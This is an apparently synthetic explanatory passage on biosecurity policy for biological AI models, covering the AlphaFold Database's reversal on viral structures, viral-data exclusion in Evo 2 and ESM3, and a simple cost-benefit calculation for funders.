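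The AlphaFold Database has since reversed its policy of leaving out viruses. It added Litvin and colleagues' predictions in February 2026, according to Grove Lab's *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* also lists Kim and colleagues' collection. The database accepts such contributions only if they were made with AlphaFold 2. If the exclusion was meant for safety, the open weights had made it ineffective, because anyone with the skill could compute the missing entries. It mainly affected biologists who relied on looking up structures.

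Leaving data out of training affects the weights themselves. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. Chan and colleagues describe the exclusion more narrowly, as viruses known to infect humans. Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. ESM3, a protein model, also did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left out viral proteins.

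Those poor results are the purpose of the exclusion, but they also make the model less useful to virologists, including those who work on vaccines. Suppose virologists account for £2 million of the £20 million that open weights add each year. Excluding the data pays if it lowers the added yearly probability of the £10 billion event by more than

£2 million / £10 billion = 0.02 percentage points.

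Excluding some data from training gives up a tenth of the incremental return, while withholding the weights gives up all of it. It is uncertain how much the exclusion lowers the probability of harm. Chan and colleagues conclude that excluding data is not enough protection on its own, so a funder shouldn't assume that a model trained this way carries no added risk.
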